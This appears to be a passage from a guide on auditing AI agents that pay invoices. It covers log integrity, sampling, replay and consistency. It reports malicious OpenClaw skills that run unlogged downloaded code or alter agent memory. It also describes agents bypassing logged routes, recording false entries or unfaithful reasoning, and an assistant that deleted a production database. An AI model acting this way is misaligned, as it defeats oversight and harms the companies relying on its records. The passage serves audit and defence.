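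The auditor judges which of the five attributes matter for the purpose at hand. When the company produced the information, the auditor must evaluate its accuracy and completeness to the extent necessary. Under a new requirement in paragraph 13, the auditor can obtain evidence of the information's reliability by testing the controls that protect it or by performing other procedures. For the log, the auditor could test who can edit it, or compare its entries with the bank's. The auditor would not have to consider the authenticity of every record.

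The IAASB chose principles over technology-specific rules, so auditors will largely have to work out what makes an agent's log reliable. The IAASB aims to finish the standard in the last quarter of 2027, and it would take effect at least 18 months later. A company whose financial year starts in January would probably first come under it in 2030. The XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, expects the proposals to mean extra work in some audits, including work on the reliability of information (*Audit evidence & Risk response*, 2026).

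### Matching payments with records in both directions

The bank keeps its own record of the agent's payments, separate from the company's logs. The auditor should get the list of payments directly from the bank if possible, because the company could change the file before passing it on. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor can test whether the company modified the information, or test its controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. The policy statement's examples include cash receipts and shipping documents, and a bank file also seems to fit. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*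 (2025), a notice for accountants in Wisconsin.

Suppose the auditor combines the bank's list with the user names in the payment software and attributes 31,200 of the year's payments to the agent. The auditor then looks for a decision record that matches each payment's invoice number, supplier account and amount. The auditor finds matching records for 31,050 payments, so 150 have none.

The auditor then works the other way, from records to payments. Of the company's 31,090 records in which the agent decided to pay, 40 match no payment. The bank may have rejected those transfers, an employee may have cancelled them, or some of the records may be false. If the auditor had compared only the totals, they would have found a gap of 110, because the 40 unmatched records would have offset 40 of the missing ones.

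The 150 unmatched payments could have quite different causes:

| Possible cause | What the auditor would look for | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Logging failed | Unmatched payments bunched within a few hours, and an outage in the server's own log | The decisions may have been sound, but the evidence is missing |
| Someone deleted records | Gaps in the record numbers; administrators logging in to the record store | The records are not secure, and someone may be hiding fraud |
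| Another program or a person used the agent's login | Requests from a different machine | The agent did not make these decisions |
| A second agent sent the payment | A record in a separate log, under another identifier | The evidence exists, but nothing links it to the payment |
| The company paid one invoice twice | Two transfers with the same invoice number | The company should recover the money |
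| The agent bypassed the logged route | A payment at the bank with no request in the log | Other actions may be missing too |
| The decision fell in the previous year | A record dated in the last days of December | Probably harmless |

The 150 unmatched payments are only 0.5% of the agent's total, but they may not resemble the rest. A payment that bypassed the log is more likely than most to have bypassed a control too. A sample drawn from the decision records could never include these payments. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the bank's list, and should not replace a selected payment just because it has no record.

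The bank's list doesn't cover invoices that the agent held or escalated, because no money moved. For those, the auditor can start from the 40,000 invoice numbers that the invoice system assigned on arrival and look for a decision on each. Refused payment requests don't appear on the bank's list either, so the auditor has to compare the log with the payment software's list of refusals. The auditor can check the agent's other tools in the same way. If the agent can send emails, the auditor can compare its records with the mail server's, and if it can edit supplier details, with the supplier file's history of changes.

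### Shared logins, sub-agents and unlogged routes

A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. Suppose an older payment program and two administrators also use the invoice agent's service account. The payment software will attribute their payments to the agent, so some of the 150 payments could be theirs. The auditor may be able to tell the payments apart by the machine that sent each request, if the company kept that information.

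Any payments the agent made through an employee's login are harder to notice, because they will appear among the employee's payments and not among the 31,200. The auditor should therefore start with all the company's supplier payments and establish who or what made each one.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that an agent that signs records should use a key tied to its own identity, never a long-lived key shared with others. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, not an adopted standard, and expires on November 19, 2026. Following the proposal would prevent confusion about who acted in future, but would not help an auditor identify who used a shared login in the past.

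A sub-agent is an agent that does part of a task for another agent. If the invoice agent decides to pay and a sub-agent sends the money, the decision and the payment may be recorded in two logs under different case numbers. The sub-agent could also retry after a slow response from the bank and pay twice for one decision. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant attach a shared identifier to its records. Separate delegation records would show who passed authority to whom, for what and within what limits, and no participant could remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain of delegation.

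Some actions may bypass the log. Nian and colleagues report a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can extend with "skills" (add-ons containing instructions for the agent). One community-contributed skill included a command to download a program from the internet and run it immediately. Anything that program did would not have appeared in any protected record. Another skill contained an instruction to edit a memory file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions.

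An invoice agent that can run code might reach the bank's payment service directly in the same way. The auditor can test this by trying to send a small payment from the agent's environment without using the logged route. The attempt should fail. A failed attempt in February shows only that the direct route was closed then, so the auditor also needs the history of changes to the network settings and access rights.

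### Four levels of protection against editing

Matching records with payments reveals missing entries and wrong amounts, but not edits to information the bank never sees, such as the result of a search of the call register. To detect those edits, the auditor depends on how the company protects its log. Nian and colleagues rank this protection on four levels. The last column of the table lists weaknesses in each method that an auditor should look for.

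| Level | Protection | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of detecting changes | Edit or delete any entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them | Alter an entry's content, if the storage software has a flaw or an administrator can override it |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash | Rewrite the edited entry and all later ones |
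| 3: signed | A digital signature lets an outsider verify entries without relying on the original system | Sign a false version, if they control the signing key |

Any change to a text almost certainly changes its hash, the short code that a program computes from it. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from its content together with the previous entry's hash. If r_i is the content of entry i and H is the hashing program, then

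h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

Here is a chain of three entries about the $9,400 payment. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call register searched; no call found | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $9,400 to new account | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | Bank confirmed transfer | a93f | 52d8 |

Suppose an employee later changes Entry 1 to "Call register searched; call completed". When the auditor recomputes its hash, the result is d06b instead of 7c1e. The employee can replace the stored hash with d06b, but Entry 2 still contains 7c1e as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer match. If the employee changes that value too, the hash of Entry 2 changes and no longer matches the previous hash stored in Entry 3.

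With enough access, however, the employee can continue to the end and recompute every hash. The chain will then be consistent again, with a new final hash of, say, 6e47. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 52d8, kept where the employee could not change it. A company could send its auditor the latest hash and the number of entries every evening. The count helps the auditor see whether someone has removed entries from the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

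Signatures make this kind of rewriting harder. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But if the private key is on the same server as the log, an administrator who can rewrite the log may also be able to sign the new version. An auditor should ask who holds the key before relying heavily on Level 3. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest an auditing service that has its own key and also registers records in an append-only log called a transparency log. This log issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later credibly deny that the record existed with that content when it was registered.

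It also matters when a record was signed. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old record cannot rule out earlier changes. If the company signed all its September records on December 31, nobody could use the signatures to detect edits made in October.

A chain cannot show that an entry was true, even if the chain is flawless and each entry was signed at the moment of the event. If the agent wrote "call completed" when nobody had called, the chain would preserve the false statement. It also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log. If the payment software failed to report a transfer, the next entry would link to the one before the missing event, with no visible gap. The auditor needs the call register or the phone company's records to catch the false statement, and the bank's list of transfers to catch the missing one.

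### Records from the agent and records from a gateway

The company can let the agent write its own log or capture the agent's messages through a gateway, a separate program that passes the agent's requests to the model and tools and keeps a copy. Suppose the agent's log for one invoice reads "supplier history checked, no recent changes". The gateway's copy might show that the agent searched under the wrong supplier number, or that the search returned a change of bank details that the agent overlooked. An auditor who had only the agent's log would have no reason to doubt it.

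Kuehlewind and Birkholz favour independent capture for this reason. In their design, tools and services record each request as they receive it, instead of relying on the agent's report. They accept that an agent's own records can be useful for monitoring, but argue that these records cannot by themselves give an outsider proof the agent cannot dispute. They also allow the software that hosts an agent to record it, since this is simpler to set up, but warn that the recorder and the agent could then work together to falsify the record. To counter this, they recommend an independent recorder or outside registration.

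A gateway misses any action that takes another route, and its copy of the agent's reasoning text is no better evidence of what caused a decision than the agent's own log. It is independent of the agent but not of the company's administrators, who run it. A dishonest administrator could switch it off or edit its files. Even with a good gateway, the records must still be matched with bank payments, because the bank is independent of both the agent and the administrators.

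The agent's log is still worth keeping because the auditor can compare it with the gateway's copy and investigate any differences, which may come from a fault in the agent or a missing message. The auditor can also check the gateway by sending a few known test invoices through the system and confirming that the gateway recorded every step.

### What Nian and colleagues measured

Nian and colleagues report how common weak foundations are, how much overhead protection adds, and what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. These measurements come from separate studies, so they do not show how one system would perform on all three.

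To assess current software, the researchers scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with Agent Audit, a program that examines an agent's code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings. Agent Audit classed 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The researchers argue that software lacking such basic checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

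That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scan measured security flaws, not the quality of logs. The researchers call the result a lower bound on the problem, but there could be fewer than 617 real flaws, because automated scanners raise false alarms. A later version of the same tool produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, then classified 615 of them (90%) as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the rate may differ for the other six projects. The researchers did not examine any commercial systems, such as one a company might buy to pay its invoices.

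Aegis, the tool with the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, scans each call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. It stores the result in a signed hash chain, which is Level 3. It delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a company need not avoid protected records for fear of slowing its agent down.

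The evidence that Aegis makes the right decisions is weaker. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected them. Even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, blocking all 48 would be compatible with missing about 6% of such attacks overall. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes five calls for each of 40,000 invoices a year would trigger about 2,400 false alarms annually. Aegis records which program made each call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

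A proposed method called implicit execution tracing lets an auditor estimate which agent wrote each part of a text when logs are missing. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later look for these statistical patterns. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the boundaries between the agents' contributions and the order of those contributions.

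In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the method's score for naming the right agent fell to 21% to 24%, while the alternatives scored 0% to 4%. If this score is a simple share of correct answers, it is not much use to an auditor, because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The researchers also tested the method with shuffled boundaries and redacted text, but not against an opponent trying to erase the patterns.

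The company has to set up the method before the agents write anything, and it needs control over how the model chooses words, which a customer renting a model usually lacks. Even then, the auditor learns only who wrote a text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record. For the 150 payments without decision records, it might help identify who wrote a surviving email about an invoice, but it could not restore the supplier details the agent had when it paid.

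## How many decisions to sample and how often to re-run them

Once the auditor has matched the records with the bank's payments, reviewers can start grading decisions. They can't grade all 40,000, so the auditor has to decide how many invoices to sample, and from which groups, to estimate how often the agent goes wrong across the year's work. With an agent, the auditor also has to decide how many times to re-run it on the same invoice to see how consistently it makes the same decision.

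### What a sample without deviations supports

Suppose the agent decides a share p of invoices badly. A randomly drawn invoice is then sound with probability 1 − p, and a random sample of n invoices contains no deviations with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the sample size at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 invoices. For p = 1%, it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. Auditors say that 59 clean cases support a deviation rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would be clean at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 5%.

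Solving the same equation for p gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves open:

| Clean sample | Upper bound on the deviation rate | Bad decisions this allows among 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 4,500 |
| 59 | 5.0% | About 2,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 1,200 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 400 |

A sample of 25, the starting size in Linford & Co's training example, is therefore weak evidence about an agent. The auditor in that example expanded the sample to 40 after finding one deviation. But one deviation in 40 gives an upper bound of 11.4% on the deviation rate, according to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American accounting guide. This supports almost exactly the same conclusion as 25 cases with no deviations.

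The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls on auditors to set a tolerable rate and decide how much risk of a misleading sample they will accept, but it does not require them to use these formulas. It suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less for an auditor who relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. A clean sample of 25 supports a rate below 10% only if the auditor accepts 90% confidence, which gives an upper bound of 8.8%.

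A tolerable rate of 5% may also be too high for this agent, since it would allow 2,000 bad decisions a year. The PCAOB notes that a deviation does not always cause an error in the accounts. For example, a payment can be proper even though it lacks a required approval. This is true of many of the agent's invoices, but a company is unlikely to accept that argument for payments where the payee's bank account has changed.

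### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes random selection, one stable process and independent cases. Agents make each of these harder to secure.

In a random sample, every invoice has the same chance of being selected. If the auditor draws from the decision records instead of the bank's list, the 150 payments without decision records can't be selected. Taking the first 59 invoices in the log isn't random either, and they may all come from a few quiet days in January.

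Whether the process stays stable matters only if the auditor applies the whole year's rate to December alone or to next year. A vendor's update or the growth of the agent's memory can change the rate over time.

Independence fails when the auditor draws invoices in clusters. If the agent misreads the layout that one supplier uses, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier, so the auditor learns little more from 30 of them than from one. A sample of 59 invoices from two suppliers has this problem. Drawing invoices one at a time from the full list avoids it, even though the agent's errors are correlated. Independence also fails when the auditor counts several decisions about one invoice, or several runs on it, as separate cases.

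### Two samples for two versions of the model

The vendor updated the invoice agent's model after 24,000 invoices, so the auditor draws one random sample from those invoices and another from the 16,000 processed after the update. A sample of 59 supports a deviation rate below 5% only if it contains no deviations. With one deviation, the auditor needs a sample of 93, and with two, 124. The auditor expects a few deviations and draws 150 invoices from each version, which allows for up to two deviations in each sample.

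The reviewers find 2 deviations in the sample from the old version and 9 in the sample from the new one. To calculate an upper bound from x deviations in n cases, the auditor finds the rate p at which a sample would contain x or fewer deviations only 5% of the time:

Σ_{i=0}^{x} C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i invoices out of n. For x = 0, this is the earlier formula again. A spreadsheet can solve it, with these results:

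| Sample | Deviations | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 of 150 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| New version | 9 of 150 | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| Both, pooled | 11 of 300 | 3.7% | 6.0% |

At a tolerable rate of 5%, the old version passes and the new one fails. An auditor who pooled the samples and looked only at the observed rate of 3.7% would pass the agent for the whole year. If the auditor instead compared the pooled upper bound of 6.0% with the tolerable rate, the agent would narrowly fail, and the auditor might respond by drawing more invoices. If the pooled rate stayed at 3.7%, a sample of 1,500 would lower the bound to about 4.6%, and the agent would pass even though the version now paying the invoices had not improved.

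The pooled figure is also wrong as an estimate for the year, because the new version supplied half of the sample but handled only 40% of the invoices. Scaling up each sample separately gives 320 bad decisions by the old version and 960 by the new one, a total of 1,280, or 3.2% of all invoices.

Nine deviations in 150 don't prove that the new version's rate is above 5%. An agent with a rate of exactly 5% would produce nine or more in about a third of such samples. But an auditor who wants to rely on the agent needs evidence that the rate is below 5%, and this sample doesn't provide it. The evidence that the update made a difference is stronger. If both versions had the same rate, at least 9 of the 11 deviations would fall in the second sample only about 3% of the time.

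All this requires the auditor to know when the model changed. Farao, in *How Auditing Agentic AI Is Different*, an article for the consultancy ERMProtect, reports that some organisations tested their controls on one version of a model, and the controls stopped working when the vendor moved them to a newer version, though he doesn't name the organisations. A company can check for such changes by running the agent every week on the same 50 past invoices. If the decisions on several invoices change in the same week, the auditor has a likely date at which to divide the sample, even if the vendor gave no notice.

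### Sampling by risk

A random sample of 150 mostly contains ordinary invoices. Suppose the agent paid 2,000 of the year's invoices despite a discrepancy, in proportion to each version's workload. Only seven or eight of them would turn up in each sample, too few to show how well the agent judges discrepancies. The PCAOB says that auditors may be able to use smaller samples if they divide items into similar groups. It says so about tests of amounts in the accounts, but the reasoning also applies to decisions. The auditor's plan for the invoice agent might be:

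| Group | Invoices | Number examined |
|---|---|---|
| All invoices, old version | 24,000 | 150 at random |
| All invoices, new version | 16,000 | 150 at random |
| Paid despite a discrepancy | 2,000 | 59 more from each version |
| First payment after a change of bank details | 40 | All |

The reviewers would grade at most 458 invoices. If two of them each spend 20 minutes on every invoice, this would take about 305 hours, so the company and the auditor have good reason to agree on the groups beforehand. The auditor should report the additional samples separately, because adding them to the random samples would give discrepancies too much weight in the overall rate.

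*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives a general reason for this extra work on risky groups. Most agent failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic, so the failure rate is a poor measure of the damage. Missing all 40 call-backs, for example, would hardly change the overall rate.

The auditor doesn't need to sample for rules that a program can check on all 40,000 invoices, such as the call-back rule and the ban on splitting. Checking every invoice removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but the PCAOB notes that an auditor who tests every transaction can still miss an error, for example because the procedure does not suit the purpose. A program that looks only for payments with the same invoice number will miss a split in which the agent added "A" and "B" to the number.

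### Why the sample should contain whole task histories

An agent may make five or more tool calls for each invoice, so the company's log could contain 200,000 calls. An auditor who samples individual calls can miss a split invoice, because each half looks proper by itself. The auditor can also miss a skipped step, because the log lists only the steps that happened. If the agent never opened the supplier's history, for example, none of its recorded calls will be wrong.

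The auditor should therefore sample invoices and retrieve everything the agent did about each one, including refused requests, retries and the work of sub-agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* likewise recommends measuring an agent over a whole task, since its reliability depends on how it acts throughout. Calls about one invoice also depend on each other, so 300 calls from 60 invoices would be much weaker evidence than 300 separate cases.

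### How to replay a decision

In a replay, the auditor runs the agent again on the stored context of a past decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what to hold fixed: the case, the model, the instructions, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the state of the surrounding systems, and the parser, which is the software that turns the model's text into a decision such as "pay" or "hold".

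Two faults in his older records show why such details matter. The logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had left the temperature out of its requests, so the models ran at the provider's default. And when the parser could not find a decision in a model's answer, it entered a default decision without marking it as one. If the invoice agent's software entered "hold" in the same way, ten garbled answers would look like ten consistent decisions to hold the invoice.

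A replayed agent must not pay anyone, so the auditor has to give it simulated tools. The simplest method is to store every tool response during the original run and return it when the agent makes the same request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each stored response by the tool name and a hash of the arguments. When the replayed agent requests the supplier's record, it gets the record as it stood on September 14. When it sends a payment request, the simulated tool returns a confirmation without making a payment.

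A replay runs into difficulty when the agent makes a query it did not make the first time. For example, it may search the call register by the supplier's name instead of the supplier's number, and no stored response exists for that search. Khatchadourian says that an experiment needs an explicit rule for such queries. One option is to stop the replay and count it as unmatched. But if the auditor then drops the unmatched replays, only runs that followed the original path remain, and the agent will look more consistent than it is. A better option is to restore a copy of the company's systems as of the date of the decision, so that the simulated tools can handle new queries too. This takes more work but is probably worth it for the riskiest invoices.

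The copy has to return to its starting state after every run. Otherwise the second replay would find the invoice already paid, and the agent might rightly hold it as a duplicate. The date also has to be reset to the day of the original payment. If the agent read the real clock in February, a change of bank details made on September 11 would appear five months old, when it was three days old at the time of the payment.

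### Playing back stored answers

A playback also starts from the record of a past decision, but the model does not run. The software takes the model's and tools' answers from the record and repeats everything else. An auditor can use a playback to check that the record is complete and that the surrounding software worked as the company describes. It does not show whether the model would decide the same way again.

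*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a faithful playback:

1. The task, starting state, program code and configuration are fixed.
2. The software between the model and the tools always does the same thing in the same situation.
3. The record contains every outside influence, including the model's answers, the tools' results and the order in which the software scheduled its work.
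4. The playback uses a stored answer only after checking that the request and its place in the sequence match.

*The Log is the Agent* applies a similar check in its strict mode. Software that reads the clock fails that check but can pass in a permissive mode, so an auditor should ask which mode a company used before accepting a successful playback as evidence.

How a company organises its files also affects what an auditor can find. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor had to find evidence in 44 records from tests of an agent that develops financial strategies. When the files were linked and ordered by workflow stage, it found all the evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files were not organised this way, and 28% when it had only the final files. The researchers could not replay any decisions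 under either of these conditions. The successful replays reused a stored proposal from one of the system's models instead of requesting a new one, so they show that the records were complete but do not test whether the model was consistent.

### When the vendor retires the model

Replaying a decision requires the model that made it, and a customer who rents a model has no copy. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records agents and offers four ways to revisit a run. The four ways differ in how much an auditor can still do after the vendor withdraws the model.

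| Mode | What runs | What an auditor can learn | Possible without the old model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The original model and tools | Whether the agent repeats its decision | No |
| Mocked | The surrounding software, with the model's stored answers | Whether the software still behaves the same way | Yes |
| Semantic | A model that may be newer | How another model decides the same case | Yes |
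| Forensic | Nothing | What the record contains | Yes |

If the vendor retires the old version in December, an auditor who arrives in February can still read the record of every decision and have reviewers grade them, so the deviation rate for the first 24,000 invoices can still be determined. But the auditor can no longer re-run the old model to find out whether a bad payment was a rare slip or something it did every time. Running the new model on the same invoice doesn't help, because the new model may handle it better or worse.

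A company can require in its contract that the provider give notice before withdrawing a model and keep it available until the audit is over. Without these terms, the auditor should choose the cases and run the replays before the model is retired. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the model file.

The experimental *NovaFabric* software has a serious gap in its mocked mode, which supplies the model's stored answers but not the tools' stored responses, so the tools still contact real systems. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that in a test of ten scenarios, this mode never called a live model, but only two of the ten tasks that used tools finished. A company with such software would have to replace the payment tool with a simulation before any replay.

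### Variation between invoices and within one

Two agents can have the same deviation rate for very different reasons. Suppose Agent A has a 90% chance of deciding well on each invoice. Agent B always decides well on 90% of invoices and always badly on the other 10%, perhaps because those are in a language it misreads. If the auditor runs each agent once on each of 1,000 invoices, each agent will make about 100 bad decisions.

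Running both agents five times on each invoice would distinguish them. Agent A would decide well all five times on 59% of the invoices (0.9^5), and Agent B on 90%. The company could improve Agent A's results by running it three times on each invoice and taking the majority decision, which would be right about 97% of the time. A majority vote wouldn't help Agent B, because it repeats the same mistakes on every run, so the company would have to find out what the 10% of invoices it gets wrong have in common.

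Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure the difference with the intraclass correlation. If σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs on the same case, then

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

For Agent A, ρ is 0, because every invoice is equally risky and the results differ only by chance. For Agent B, ρ is 1, because the invoice fully determines the result. The higher ρ is, the less an auditor learns from running the same invoice again.

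To see how much less, suppose the auditor runs the agent m times on each of n invoices. The nm runs carry about as much information on the average deviation rate as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 60 invoices, 5 runs each and ρ = 0.8, this is 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 300 / 4.2, or about 71. An auditor who claimed to have tested 300 cases would have the evidence of 71. If all 300 runs were clean, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of about 1%, whereas 71 clean cases support only about 4%.

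Adding more runs per invoice hardly helps, because as m grows the formula approaches n/ρ, which is 75 in this example. A thousand runs on each of the 60 invoices would still give less information than one run on each of 76 invoices.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ on two sets of questions that require agents to search for information and reason about it, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The value of 0.8 in the example is therefore at the pessimistic end. With ρ = 0.30, the 300 runs would be worth about 136 cases. These figures are based on right and wrong answers to questions, not payment decisions, so an auditor would have to estimate ρ for the invoice agent from a trial.

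They also show why a fixed budget of runs should go to more cases rather than more runs per case. If the variance between cases is five times the variance within them, 100 cases with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than 10 cases with 40 runs each, although both designs use 400 runs. Another formula in the same paper calculates the standard error of an agent's accuracy by dividing by the total number of runs, which treats all runs as independent. An auditor should be careful with this formula, because with 5 runs per invoice and ρ = 0.8, it would make the margin of error only about half as wide as it should be.

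Another reason to prefer more invoices is that the company paid each invoice once, and the year's deviation rate depends only on those decisions. If the agent wrongly paid an invoice in September but correctly holds it in every replay, the September payment is still a deviation.

### The advice to run a scenario 30 to 100 times

Farao argues that a single test of an agent is inconclusive and that auditors should run the same scenario 30 to 100 times. He doesn't explain where this range comes from, and it makes sense for some purposes but not others.

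The advice is wasteful for estimating the deviation rate over the year. Going from 5 to 30 runs on each of 60 invoices would take 1,500 more runs, and with ρ = 0.8 they would add only as much information as about three more invoices.

For one important scenario, such as a payment just after a change of bank details, 30 to 100 re-runs are reasonable. If the agent skips the call-back in 10% of runs, an auditor has only a 41% chance of seeing it happen in five runs, but a 96% chance in 30. Thirty clean runs support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 9.5% on that scenario, and 100 support a rate below 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean runs. A clean result applies only to the scenario tested. The agent might behave differently if the supplier's history were longer or the email about the change more insistent, so running ten variants 30 times each would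 usually be more informative than running one 300 times.

Repeated runs also help diagnose a known deviation. If the auditor replays the $9,400 payment 20 times and the agent pays every time, its chance of paying in that situation is at least 86%, with 95% confidence, and the company should look for the same mistake on similar invoices. If the agent pays only once in 20 replays, the decision was probably close, and clearer instructions might settle it. The auditor shouldn't count the original payment as one of the runs, because they picked that invoice for having gone wrong. The replays also serve as a baseline for later ones in which the auditor changes one fact.

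The number of runs needed to measure consistency depends on the task. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of ρ settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier tasks and after about 32 on the hardest. With too few runs, the estimates were too high. On the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64. Farao's minimum of 30 fits the hard tasks well, though he may not have chosen it for this purpose.

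An auditor comparing agents must run each one the same number of times. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that all runs agree is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight. An agent run three times can therefore look more consistent than an identical agent run eight times.

### How consistently agents repeat their work

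Researchers used to report whether an agent could complete a task, often from a single run. In 2024, the benchmark tau-bench introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Its agents handle simulated customer requests, such as refunds and changes to bookings. For independent attempts with a success probability of p,

pass^k = p^k

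The more common pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can try five times and keep the best result. An invoice agent gets one attempt, so its rate of good decisions is p, and the auditor can use pass^k to measure how dependable those decisions are.

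In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA and in a subset of tau-bench from which other researchers had removed faulty tasks. They set the temperature to zero wherever the vendor allowed it. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but consistency remained low, even for the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

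Their consistency score is strict. An agent that succeeds at a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)², so five successes in five runs score 1, but four in five score only 0.36. A low score therefore does not mean that an agent's results are close to random. Five failures also score 1, so a high score can come from consistent failure.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on repeated runs, agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (average similarity of 0.87) but varied more in the arguments they gave to the tools (similarity of 0.69). Agents were correct 90% of the time when the choice and order of tools were stable, compared with 61% when they were not. Differences in arguments were not significantly related to correctness. The paper concludes that an organisation can use stable tool choices as a sign of reliability without knowing the right answers.

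*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found, over 8,000 runs, that consistent agents tended to be correct, but the pattern reversed on hard tasks. Models behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and hard task, and gave wrong answers in 52 of them. An auditor therefore has good reason to send an invoice to a reviewer when an agent's decisions on it are inconsistent, but shouldn't treat consistency as a reason to skip the review, especially for difficult invoices.

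Khatchadourian's older experiments show that comparing only final decisions can miss differences in the actions an agent took. On errors in financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. If an invoice agent held an invoice in all three runs but told an employee in only one, the supplier might wait a long time for its money in the other two.

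Runs can also appear to agree because their records are faulty. In a later test, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs in which the agents had repeated everything exactly, and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. Agreement between the records stayed at 100%, because every record had lost the same calls. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half of the runs, because the other half had no required tools. Comparing the records with a separate log, kept by the software that ran the tools, revealed every deletion. The auditor should therefore compare the record of each replay with such a log before counting how often the agent repeated itself.

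Even a large and carefully recorded set of staged tests may not represent live behaviour, because databases, formats and tools change after the test. Rabanser and colleagues cite agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database.

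## Testing whether the stated reason moved the decision

Replaying an invoice shows an auditor how often the agent repeats its decision, but not which facts the decision depends on. For the $9,400 payment, the agent's stated reason cited the match and the limit but not the recent change of bank details. The agent may have given the change no weight, or it may have weighed the change and left it out of the explanation. To find out, the auditor can remove the change from the stored case and run the agent again.

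### How a model produces its reasoning text

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The model processes this text when it generates the action, so the reasoning can influence the action. But the text is not a record of what happened inside the model. To produce each token, the model performs a very large number of calculations on everything it has read so far (a forward pass), and only the resulting token enters the text.

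A fact can affect a model's calculations without appearing in its written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares writing out the reasoning to compression that loses detail, because the model has to turn calculations spread across its network into a single sequence of sentences.

The text can also contain a reason that played no part in the decision. The model has learned from human writing how people justify payments, and "the invoice matches the order" would fit almost any payment. Training may not correct this, because developers often reward reasoning models for correct final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer while giving an inaccurate explanation.

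Explanations requested later are weaker still. If the auditor asks in February why the agent paid in September, a new run of the model reads the old record and writes a plausible account. It has no memory of the original calculations.

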